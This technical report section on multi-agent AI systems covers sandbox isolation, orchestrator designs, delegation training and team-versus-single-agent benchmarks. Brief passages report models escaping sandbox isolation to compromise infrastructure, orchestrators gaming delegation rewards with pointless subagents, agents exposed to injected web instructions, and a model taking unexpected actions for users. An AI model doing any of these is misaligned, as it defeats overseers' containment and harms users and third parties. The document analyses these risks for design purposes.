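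### Isolates, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in whether they share the host's kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to memory, files and hardware. Programs in a container send their requests to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a malicious program take over the host and the other containers on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from one another and from the host.

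| Type | Kernel | Reported start time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Shares the host's kernel, and often a process too | Very short, according to the vendor | Cannot run ordinary Linux programs |
| Container | Shares the host's kernel | Milliseconds; 10 to 20 seconds in one company's test | A flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host |
| Small virtual machine (microVM) | Has its own | About 150 milliseconds | Usually needs more memory than a container |
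| Full virtual machine | Has its own | Seconds; sometimes minutes from the first request | Slow to start, and gigabytes in size |

An isolate is a compartment inside a running JavaScript engine. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated hardware removed so it starts quickly. Some products fall between the types in the table. For example, TechInformed reports that Google's Agent Sandbox uses gVisor, which places an extra kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host.

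The start times come from vendors and don't all measure the same thing. Oxide gives milliseconds for containers and seconds for virtual machines, but adds that a virtual machine can take tens of seconds or even minutes after a request to begin useful work. Tizkova, whose company sells microVMs, writes that containers took 10 to 20 seconds to start when Manus tested Docker, and that a microVM takes about 150 milliseconds. The Docker times may include preparing a large image, and a fair comparison would count that step for microVMs too.

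A vendor can also hide the delay by starting machines before anyone asks for them. Google Cloud keeps a "warm pool" of these machines and claims it can assign 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster of servers, with 90% of assignments taking no more than 200 milliseconds. Those figures are for sandboxes that are already running. The customer or the vendor has to pay for the waiting machines.

Security is a better reason than software installation to choose a virtual machine over a container. An agent may run code that nobody has read, and a separate kernel makes it harder for that code to reach another customer's work. Tizkova's other reason for Manus's choice is that a container lacks the full functionality of an operating system and the agent needs to install software. This overstates the difference, because Peng and colleagues' agents download code, install the packages it needs and run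 tests inside containers.

### How Oxide and Cloudflare supply the machines

Oxide's published example for Claude Code creates a new virtual machine for each session and deletes it afterwards. A separate, long-lived machine, which Oxide calls the orchestrator, runs ordinary software that creates and manages these virtual machines but does not plan the agent's task.

When a user starts a session, the long-lived machine receives a work order and creates a short-lived machine to run both the harness and its tool calls. A virtual machine keeps running after its main program ends, whereas a container normally exits, so Oxide configures the short-lived machine to switch itself off when the agent finishes. Another program regularly checks for machines that are off and deletes them and their disks. When nobody is using the service, only the long-lived machine remains.

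Oxide acknowledges that this is awkward. Its example for Amp, another programming agent, is simpler because Amp sends explicit commands to pause or delete a machine. Both examples create one machine per session, so subagents started within a session would share it unless the developer arranged otherwise.

Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for other companies on its worldwide network, wants agents to use a full Linux environment as little as possible. Carey and Carroll argue in *Your agent needs a computer, not a container* that the world has nowhere near enough computing capacity to give every user's agent its own container. Their alternative gives an agent one set of files and two places to run commands on them. An isolate handles light work such as editing files or processing data, and a Linux container starts when the agent needs a program that the isolate cannot run. The software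 keeps the files in sync between the two.

The model chooses between them by naming the place to run each command, and the tool's description explains what each is good for. Carey and Carroll report, without giving an error rate, that leading models choose very well. They want agents to need a container for less than 10% of their work. Cloudflare's *Preview* describes the software as an early preview, so the 10% is still a target. Cloudflare has sold isolates for almost a decade and would profit if agents came to depend on them.

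### One machine for the team, or one for each subagent

In a hierarchy, the designer also has to decide whether subagents should share a machine. Manus gives each subagent in Wide Research its own. But Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for the company's hosted agents, describes sessions in which agents have separate conversation histories but share one sandbox, file system and set of stored credentials. Up to 25 subagent conversations can be open at a time, and subagents cannot start other subagents.

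Agents that share a machine can easily hand work to each other. One subagent can clean a data file and leave it in a folder, and the next can open it there. The team also needs to install each program only once. When agents have separate machines, the harness has to copy files between machines or put the files in common storage.

Shared files can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose that two subagents are correcting the same table of ticket prices:

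1. Subagent A reads the table.
2. Subagent B reads the table.
3. A corrects the price for the Prado and saves the whole table.
4. B corrects the price for the Louvre and saves the whole table.

B's copy still contains the old price for the Prado, so A's correction is lost. Neither subagent sees an error message. *Orchard* has a lock that makes commands to the same sandbox run one at a time, but it would not help here because the four steps already ran one at a time. The lock would also make subagents on a shared machine wait for one another. It is safer to give each subagent its own files and let only the orchestrator write the combined table.

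Anthropic recommends using a single session or ordinary subagents for several changes to the same file, rather than a team whose members message one another. Subagents still need clearly divided work because they can overwrite each other's changes even when they report to the same orchestrator.

Separate machines postpone the problem until the agents' results are combined. Programmers usually handle this with Git, software that compares each changed copy with the original version. Git can automatically combine edits to different parts of a file. If the same line was changed differently in two copies, Git stops and reports a conflict that someone has to resolve. Cursor's cloud agents can submit their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes. Pertschuk says these agents create more than 60% of the pull requests that Cursor merges internally.

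However, Git merges text without checking whether the combined code works. If one subagent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, the two changes merge without a conflict and the program fails. The orchestrator, or a subagent it assigns, has to run the tests again after merging, even if each part passed on its own machine.

#### Merging and speed in Wide Research

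Wide Research mostly avoids conflicting edits because each subagent researches a separate item and the main controller writes the report. Manus claims that 50 items take roughly as long as 5, that a request with 500 items gets 500 subagents, and that the last item is researched as thoroughly as the first. It gives no timings or accuracy figures to support these claims.

The controller could also run into the context limit that the subagents avoid. If 500 subagents each returned a 1,000-token report, the controller would have to read 500,000 tokens, more than many context windows hold. It could save the reports as files and combine them with a program, which works well for a table of prices. A written comparison of 500 companies is harder, because the controller would probably have to summarise the reports in groups and would lose detail at each stage.

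#### What separate machines cost

Peng and colleagues estimated the price of running 128 sandboxes, each with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, for 240 hours. The hourly figures below are calculated from their totals.

| Where the sandboxes run | Total | Per sandbox per hour |
|---|---|---|
| E2B or Daytona, two commercial services | $7,078 | 23 cents |
| *Orchard*, on ordinary rented servers | $3,362 | 11 cents |
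| *Orchard*, on discounted spare capacity | $673 | 2 cents |

At the commercial price, twenty subagents that each used a sandbox for ten minutes would cost about 77 cents, excluding the language model. That is little for one research report, but a million such reports a month would cost about $770,000. The estimates come from *Orchard*, whose own system is the cheapest option in the table. The cloud provider can also take back spare capacity at short notice, which matters more to someone waiting for a report than to a researcher who can repeat a run.

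Sharing one machine costs less, particularly when the subagents spend most of their time waiting for the model. But if they all compile programs or open browsers at once, they compete for the same processor and memory.

#### How far damage spreads

On a shared machine, one subagent can delete a folder that the others need, fill the disk or install a malicious package that reads everyone's files. If the machine crashes, the whole team stops. Anthropic's original design had a similar problem. When its single container failed, the state of everything else the model was working with was also lost.

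With separate machines, this kind of damage affects only one subagent. Manus also claims that one subagent's error or fabrication does not spread to the others. That is plausible, since subagents do not communicate with each other, but the controller reads all their reports and can copy a false finding into the final answer. Several subagents can also make the same mistake on separate machines, because they are all copies of the same agent.

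Anthropic's newer design allows an arrangement between the two. No machine belongs permanently to one agent, so an agent can pass its machine to another. A subagent that writes a program could then hand the machine, with the program and all its settings, to a subagent that tests it. Only one of them would use the files at a time, and neither would have to copy them.

### Google's Agent Compute Engine

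Google announced a service called Agent Compute Engine on 22 October 2026. Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) write in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that Google built it because existing computing services cannot run "hundreds of millions of these agents at planet scale". This is the scale Google is designing for, not a count of agents running today.

A Google service gives each agent a microVM with its own kernel and full administrator rights inside it. When the agent is idle, the service suspends the microVM to free its processor and memory, and later restores its files and memory contents. According to IT之家's *谷歌推出 ACE 服务*, a Chinese report on the announcement, Google tested this with 200,000 agents and found that suspending and resuming took less than 500 milliseconds. Google ran the test on its own system, and customers cannot yet repeat it. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of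 Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini work agent already uses the service and that a customer preview should follow in the coming months, with no firm date or price.

A server can hold many more agents if most of them are suspended. IT Brief Australia describes a Google test of another of the company's services. One server ran 133 copies of the agent OpenClaw when set up for speed and 274 when set up for low cost, the latter with start times below five seconds. The comparison figure for microVMs was 61. Such gains depend on how often the agents are idle, so a team of subagents that all start work together would benefit much less.

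Other vendors publish totals that are not comparable because they count machines created. ciw.news' *Manus AI* repeats Manus's claim to have created more than 80 million virtual computers since March 2025, and Perplexity's weekly figure, mentioned earlier, is the same kind of count. Many of these machines may have existed for only a few minutes, so neither total measures how many agents work at the same time.

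### What isolation does not cover

A sandbox restricts what code can do to the computer it runs on and to neighbouring machines, but it does not determine whether the user wants an action. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) separates sandboxing from permissions for this reason. An agent in a perfectly isolated workspace can still delete user data that is stored only there, and a rule that requires approval for deletions cannot restrain a program that has escaped its sandbox.

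The gap is larger when the machine has a network connection. If a user logs in to their email in the agent's browser, the agent can read, send and delete messages. The hypervisor does not block this, because at its level the activity is just a browser exchanging data with a website. The same applies to an online shop, a company database or a cloud storage account. If a company runs the agent on a machine inside its own network, as Cursor allows, the agent may be able to reach internal services that are closed to the public internet.

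Vendors increasingly keep passwords and access keys off the agent's machine. In Anthropic's service, a separate program called a proxy fetches the credential and calls the outside service on the agent's behalf. ServerNews' *Google Cloud представила Agent Compute Engine* reports that Google's design works similarly. An attacker who takes over the machine then cannot steal the password. But the agent can still use whatever access the proxy provides, so a misled agent could delete a customer's record without seeing the key. How an orchestrator should divide this access among its subagents is a separate problem.

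Network access also needs limits. @IT's *ミリ秒起動・追加コストゼロでAI生成コードを隔離実行 「Cloud Run sandboxes」公開* (2026) describes a Google sandbox that blocks all outgoing connections unless the developer allows them. It also hides the host's credentials and discards any files the code writes unless someone exports them. This suits a script that calculates profit margins from data it already has. A subagent that researches museums needs the web, but each site it can reach could expose it to harmful instructions or receive private data from it.

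The isolation can also fail. Gertler and colleagues recount OpenAI's report that in July 2026 its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to others. The tests show that a capable model can escape an environment its developer believed was closed, but not how often this would happen to an ordinary user, because OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its released products.

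Deleting the virtual machine or returning it to an earlier snapshot undoes only the agent's changes to that machine. This restores a file that the agent damaged there, but it doesn't recall an email the agent sent, and a record the agent deleted from an outside database stays deleted unless the database has its own backup.

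## How is a model trained to delegate?

A developer can give a model instructions about delegation in its prompt or train it to choose when to delegate. Anthropic's rules on how many subagents to start are an example of prompting. Such rules are easy to read and change, but they cover only the situations the developers thought of. In reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, the model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. The developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and the model learns by trial and error when delegating leads to higher scores.

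Developers can train a model to delegate and also instruct it to do so. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate. In its tests, the company also used the delegation tool's description to advise the model to launch several agents at the same time whenever possible.

### Only the orchestrator learns

Moonshot trains its model to delegate with parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), which its Kimi Team describes in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). In the tests, the orchestrator has tools for searching, browsing and running code, and two more for delegation. It uses the first to create a subagent, writing a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions the subagent will follow. It uses the second to assign that subagent a task, and the subagent sends back a single message when it is done.

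Training adjusts only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier version of the model, and the algorithm treats their reports as observations, much as it would treat results from a search engine. The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents.

The first problem is unclear credit. Suppose twenty subagents look up museums, nineteen do it correctly, one invents a ticket price, and the grader marks the whole spreadsheet as wrong. If the algorithm adjusted all twenty subagents using that score, it would discourage nineteen good searches. A correct final answer can also hide a subagent's mistake.

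The other reason to train only the orchestrator is that learning would be unstable if the subagents were trained too. A brief that worked well might later produce a different result, and the orchestrator would have to keep adapting to subagents that kept changing.

When the subagents are frozen, training adjusts only the orchestrator, which still gets a low score if a subagent causes the failure by misreading a clear brief. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* therefore goes too far when it claims that all credit and responsibility clearly belong to the orchestrator's decisions. Over many attempts with the same subagents, though, the effect of such mistakes on the scores should largely average out.

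To save computing power, Moonshot started with small subagents and switched to larger ones later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes the training as "frozen-then-joint", which suggests that the subagents eventually learned too. But according to the technical report, Moonshot deliberately avoided training the orchestrator and subagents together.

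Moonshot also encouraged delegation by designing practice tasks that one agent working in sequence would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searches of many independent sources, others required several lines of reasoning that were combined only at the end, and others involved long documents or large numbers of downloads. None of the prompts contained an explicit instruction to work in parallel.

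### The reward

The score for each attempt has three parts:

r_PARL = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how good the final answer is. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their subtasks. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much these two auxiliary terms count.

Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on working as a single agent. A model that has just begun to delegate probably does it badly, so its first attempts may score lower than working alone. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the model could stop delegating before it learned to do it well.

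An orchestrator that is rewarded for starting subagents can earn the reward by starting many that have nothing useful to do. The Kimi Team calls this "spurious parallelism" and uses r_finish, a reward for completed subtasks, to prevent it. This is only a partial remedy, because the orchestrator can still earn r_finish by assigning trivial subtasks.

The invented example below shows how the terms work together. Three attempts at the same task are scored early in training, when both weights are 0.2, and again at the end, when both are zero.

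| Attempt | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Early reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ten useful subagents, all finish, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Thirty pointless subagents, six finish, wrong answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Moonshot's algorithm compares each attempt with the average reward for the same task. Early in training, the average is 0.88. The useful team scores 0.52 above it, and the agent that worked alone scores 0.12 above it. Training makes both approaches more likely, but it reinforces teamwork more. At the end of training, the two correct attempts are equally far above the average.

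Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero. If they stayed at 0.2, the orchestrator would keep earning a bonus for starting subagents, even on a question it could answer with one search. Once the weights reach zero, using a team earns a higher reward only if the team produces a better answer.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also needed a way to tell whether a team saves time. It limits each attempt by the number of critical steps, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another:

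CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

The formula divides a run into stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage, normally one. S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. Only the largest S_sub,i(t) counts, because the stage lasts until the slowest subagent has finished.

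Take an invented run with four stages:

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 12, 9 and 20 | 21 | 42 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 and 8 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **Whole run** | **4** | **55** | **32** | **59** |

The second stage lasts as long as its 20-step job. If the orchestrator splits that job into two jobs of 10 steps, the longest-running subagent in the stage takes 12 steps, and the critical steps for the whole run fall from 32 to 24, though the total is still 59 steps. Splitting one of the 10-step jobs again would save nothing, because the 12-step subagent would still take the longest.

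A limit on critical steps therefore favours a well-divided team even after λ1 and λ2 have reached zero. With a limit of 40, a single agent that had to take all 59 steps in sequence would reach the limit before finishing, while the team in the table would finish in 32 critical steps.

The measure has two weaknesses. It counts steps, not seconds, so a quick search and a program that runs for ten minutes both count as one. It also ignores the total amount of work, although all 59 steps cost money. In practice, splitting a job would often increase that total, because both new subagents might have to read the same background. Kimi K2.5's general training includes a reward for using fewer tokens, but the PARL formula has no separate term for cost. Moonshot AI warns customers that a swarm task uses several times as much credit as a regular agent task.

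### How much time the swarm saved

The Kimi Team measured how long Agent Swarm and a single agent took to reach a given Item-F1 on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires agents to collect information from many sources. Item-F1 reflects both how many of the requested items an agent finds and how many of its entries are correct. For targets between 30% and 70%, the swarm was 3 to 4.5 times faster.

The swarm's speed advantage over the single agent grew as the target rose. On the relative scale in *Kimi K2.5*, the single agent's time increased from about 1.8 to more than 7.0, and the swarm's from about 0.6 to 1.6. The swarm's time more than doubled, although the technical report describes it as nearly constant.

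The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps, and says this "translates" into cutting waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. Steps and time need not fall by the same factor, so it is unclear whether the two claims rest on separate measurements. The post also mentions an 80% cut in running time in internal evaluations, which would make the swarm five times as fast, but gives few details.

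These comparisons show how much a team gains over one agent, but not how much of that gain comes from the training. A direct test would compare the trained orchestrator with the same model before PARL, giving both the same tools and a good prompt. Moonshot's main evidence for the effect of training is a chart showing that accuracy and the average number of parallel subagents both rise during training.

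*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, gives a more mixed picture. It had various models act as orchestrators and measured the average number of subagents running at once and the speedup over doing the work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Starting more subagents saves little time if they repeat one another's work or the orchestrator keeps waiting for a slow one. The result is consistent with Kimi K2.5 having learned to delegate readily but not always to divide the work well.

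### What Moonshot has published about K2.6 and K3

Moonshot has raised the limits of Agent Swarm since K2.5 but has explained much less about the training. K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's launch post of April 2026, announced limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A run that used both limits in full would average about 13 steps per subagent, compared with 15 for K2.5, so the new limits allow more subagents but not more work for each one.

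The launch post does not explain how K2.6 learned to direct a larger team. Moonshot's help page credits PARL and repeats the 4.5-times speedup figure but describes no new experiment. Its BrowseComp scores are far below those in the K2.5 technical report, and it does not explain the difference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* therefore treats the figures of 300 and 4,000 as product limits, not as evidence about training. The survey adds that the full PARL algorithm is not public even for K2.5, which makes it hard for others to reproduce.

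According to the help page, Agent Swarm now runs on Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and still has limits of 300 and 4,000. The abstract of the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with sandboxes whose state persists during long runs, but does not mention the swarm. The clearest example of delegation in Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, is an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events that used more than 20 subagents at once. That number is far below the stated limit, and the example does not show how the model learned to delegate.

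According to the same post, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request, a side effect of training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. Moonshot advises developers who need firm boundaries to state them in the prompt.

### Learning from recorded examples

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler way to train an orchestrator. The model learns to imitate recorded decisions instead of trying its own and receiving a score. Ruan and colleagues used this method for AOrchestra, whose orchestrator can only delegate or finish. They had Gemini 3 Flash direct subagents on practice tasks and collected 2,000 records of its decisions. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, with two passes through these records.

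The training looks for the model settings θ that make the recorded decisions as likely as possible:

θ* = arg max_θ Σ_t log p_θ(a*_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, including the results so far, and a*_t is what Gemini did. The formula contains no measure of success, so if Qwen3-8B writes a different brief that would have worked equally well, the training still pushes it towards Gemini's version.

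Ruan and colleagues tested the orchestrators on 165 GAIA tasks. They also tried to improve delegation without training by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the orchestrator's prompt.

| Orchestrator | Subagents' model | Correct | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.97% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.48% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.00% | $0.79 |
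| Gemini 3 Flash, original prompt | Several models | 72.12% | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, rewritten prompt | Several models | 75.15% | $0.57 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's correct answers from 94 to 113, but it remained well behind the model it had imitated. The cost per task nearly doubled, and the cost per correct answer rose from about 63 cents to 99 cents. Ruan and colleagues found that the trained model made 56% more attempts, so some of the improvement may come from trying more often rather than from writing better briefs.

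The prompt experiment lowered the average cost by about 19%, whereas imitation training had raised it. In each of five rounds, Claude read the records of six runs, with their results and costs, and proposed changes to the prompt. The number of correct answers rose only from 119 to 124, which could be chance. The difference in cost makes sense because Claude saw what each run cost, while cost played no part in the imitation training.

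*DynaFlow* (2026) also trains only the main agent by imitation, but is stricter about which examples it uses. It keeps a teacher model's run only if the final answer was correct and the subagents did substantial work. This excludes runs where the main agent solved the task itself and delegated only superficially. The student imitates the teacher's first turn, in which the main agent analyses the task and designs the whole workflow. Tests after this first stage showed that some workflows still went wrong because information got lost between agents or the main agent made errors of judgment. A second stage trains the model on a smaller, curated set of examples.

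### Other ways to reward an orchestrator

Several other projects from 2026 include the cost of delegation in the reward. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) does this in a formal model. The orchestrator calls one worker at a time, and each call to worker j costs it λc_j, where c_j is the worker's price and λ determines how much price matters. When the orchestrator stops, it receives a score R between 0 and 1 for the result. The reward for the whole run is therefore:

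R − λ · Σ c_j

Suppose a call has a price of 2 and λ is 0.05, so the penalty for making the call is 0.1. If the expected score is 0.80 without the call and 0.85 with it, the orchestrator should stop. If the call would raise the expected score to 0.95, the orchestrator should make it. If λ were zero, there would be no penalty to discourage calls that add very little.

*E³-Orch* (2026) freezes the subagents, as Moonshot does, and trains the orchestrator with separate rewards for the result, low resource use, and well-formed plans that can be carried out. It handles unclear credit differently, by branching at the orchestrator's decisions during training and comparing the alternatives. If three plans start from the same point and only one leads to the right answer, the difference probably comes from the plan, because everything before it was identical. The comparison is imperfect, since a frozen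 subagent can by chance perform well in one branch and badly in another.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) addresses the delay before an orchestrator learns whether it chose well. A subagent may take dozens of steps before it reports, and the final score comes only after several subagents have finished. The method therefore trains the orchestrator on the subagents' feedback as well as the final reward. The orchestrator could then learn that one brief lacked a necessary file even if the run succeeded. However, a subagent that has misunderstood its task may not notice a problem with the brief.

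## When does a team of agents do better than one agent?

A team tends to do better than one agent when a task splits into independent parts, or when the material is too long for one context window. A team often does worse when each step builds on the one before. Developers' own results tend to overstate the advantage of teams, because the teams use far more computation than the single agent. When researchers give both the same amount of computation, the advantage usually shrinks and often disappears.

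### Anthropic's 90% gain

On Anthropic's internal test of its research agent, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running Opus 4. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find it.

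The 90.2% is a relative gain, so if the single agent scored 40 out of 100, the team scored about 76. Anthropic gives neither score, but if the maximum was 100, the single agent can't have scored more than about 53. It therefore did poorly on many of the questions, and the result may not carry over to work that one agent already does well.

The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. Anthropic also analysed scores on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%.

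The 90.2% gain could thus come from dividing the work, from using more tokens, or from both. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to give the single agent about four times its usual number of tokens, for instance by letting it try each question several times and choose the best answer. Anthropic describes no such test, and it writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

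Anthropic defends the design by arguing that a team can still make good use of a larger token budget when one agent's context window would be full. This is plausible, but it makes a team one of several ways to use a larger budget. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, so a customer might gain more from a better model than from a team.

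### What Kimi K2.5 gained from clearing its context

Moonshot AI published scores for its Kimi K2.5 model working alone and as an Agent Swarm. For BrowseComp, the technical report *Kimi K2.5* also includes a score for a single agent that manages its context in a simple way.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that discards old context | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
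| WideSearch (Item-F1) | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The agent in the middle column deletes its whole history when the context passes a set length, then carries on. The agent in the first column cannot do this, and Moonshot counts a run as a failure if it outgrows the 256,000-token window. The score of 60.6 therefore partly reflects how often the agent exceeded that limit.

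On BrowseComp, the swarm beats the plain agent by 17.8 points, but a single agent gains 14.3 points, about four fifths of that lead, by discarding old context. The remaining 3.5 points are about 44 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions, and Moonshot ran the test only once. Much of the subagents' benefit on BrowseComp is therefore probably a fresh context window, which a small change to the harness can also give a single agent. Moonshot gives no WideSearch score for an agent that discards its context, so it is unknown whether the same holds there.

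The step budgets were probably unequal as well. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent could take 100, so ten subagents could take up to 1,000 steps. The technical report does not describe any attempt to give the single agent as many steps.

The largest gain after BrowseComp's was 16.7 points, on a benchmark that Moonshot designed to reward parallel work. Its tasks include downloading files in bulk, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words. The result shows how much a swarm can gain on tasks that suit it, but not how much it would gain on a typical task.

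### A controlled comparison on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of the team's structure. They kept the prompts and tools the same and changed the model and the topology, which is the pattern of who may send messages to whom. The revised version of the study covers 260 configurations: five topologies, six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides the single agent, the topologies were:

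- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three subagents, as in the products this report describes.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with one another as equals.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also exchange some messages.

The table shows average success rates for one agent and for the centralised team.

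| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | With an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
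| Terminal-Bench | Technical tasks in a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Records of the runs explain the two extremes. A question about a company merger divides naturally, since one subagent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent had to follow these leads in turn and often did not get far with any of them.

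All four kinds of team did worse than one agent on PlanCraft, and the independent agents did worst, scoring 70% lower. To make a stone wall, one agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe is quick and every agent can already see the inventory, so neither job needed a separate agent.

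#### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench comes closest to the work that agents do on their own virtual machines. The agent types commands into an isolated computer to configure a network, train a small model or repair a system. The 19% fall is therefore the study's most relevant result for this design, but also among its least certain.

Kim and colleagues used only the first 20 of the benchmark's 86 tasks because running them is expensive. With so few tasks, each model's score has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. GPT-5 solved 6 tasks alone and 9 with an orchestrator, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 9 alone and only 2 with one. Across the nine models in the results table, single agents solved 62 tasks in total and centralised teams solved 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 7 of the 12 lost tasks. Without it, the teams' total would be about 9% lower than the single agents' total.

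The independent agents solved 63 tasks, one more than the single agents. This suggests that the loss comes more from splitting and directing the work than from having several agents. Commands on one computer often depend on what earlier commands did, so a subagent that handles only part of the task may lack information it needs.

#### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is reasonable because a team can gain only on tasks that a single agent fails, and there are fewer of these as the single agent improves. The team can still lose through poor coordination on any task, however good the single agent is.

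The number itself is shaky. It comes from a statistical model that predicts success from the ability of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents and other properties. The threshold is the point where the estimated benefit of adding agents falls to zero:

threshold = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

The 0.040 is the estimated effect of adding agents when one agent's score is average, and the 0.236 measures how quickly that effect falls as the score rises. The result is in standard deviations above the average, and Kim and colleagues convert it to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the effect could be negative or positive.

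The evidence for the falling benefit is also weaker than the simplest analysis suggests. That analysis gives a p-value of 0.004, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern. However, the 260 configurations share only six benchmarks, so they are not independent. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105, and separately correcting for testing 19 terms at once raises it to 0.084, both above the usual limit of 0.05. Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding. The one term that passes both corrections shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent does well.

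The paper also reports that the rule held for 94% of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. Comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams reproduces that figure from the published scores. This comparison favours the teams, because the best of four scores on 20 tasks is partly due to luck. On Terminal-Bench, the rule does much worse for teams with an orchestrator. Six models scored below 45% there on their own, and only two of them improved in such a team.

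#### What the overhead and error figures count

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, and a centralised team took 27.7. The coordination overhead is the difference as a share of the single agent's turns:

(27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%

The figure counts turns of reasoning and response, which vary in length, so it does not directly measure cost. Turns that run in parallel also take less time than the same number run one after another.

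According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams only 4.4 times. The researchers estimated these figures from the tokens in execution traces, the step-by-step records of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures are not ratios of failed tasks. A team could not fail 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, because a single agent already failed more than half of them.

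For failed tasks, the ratio between teams and single agents is much smaller, at 1.1 to 1.3. The difference may be even smaller for a team with an orchestrator, since the paper's table of coordination measures gives average success rates of 46.6% for one agent and 46.3% for the centralised team. The traces support the idea that an orchestrator catches some mistakes that independent agents let through. But error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success once the statistical model accounted for the other measures.

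#### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and elsewhere that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But the iteration limits they report differ. The single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while the orchestrator could run five rounds in which three subagents took up to three iterations each, for a total of 45.

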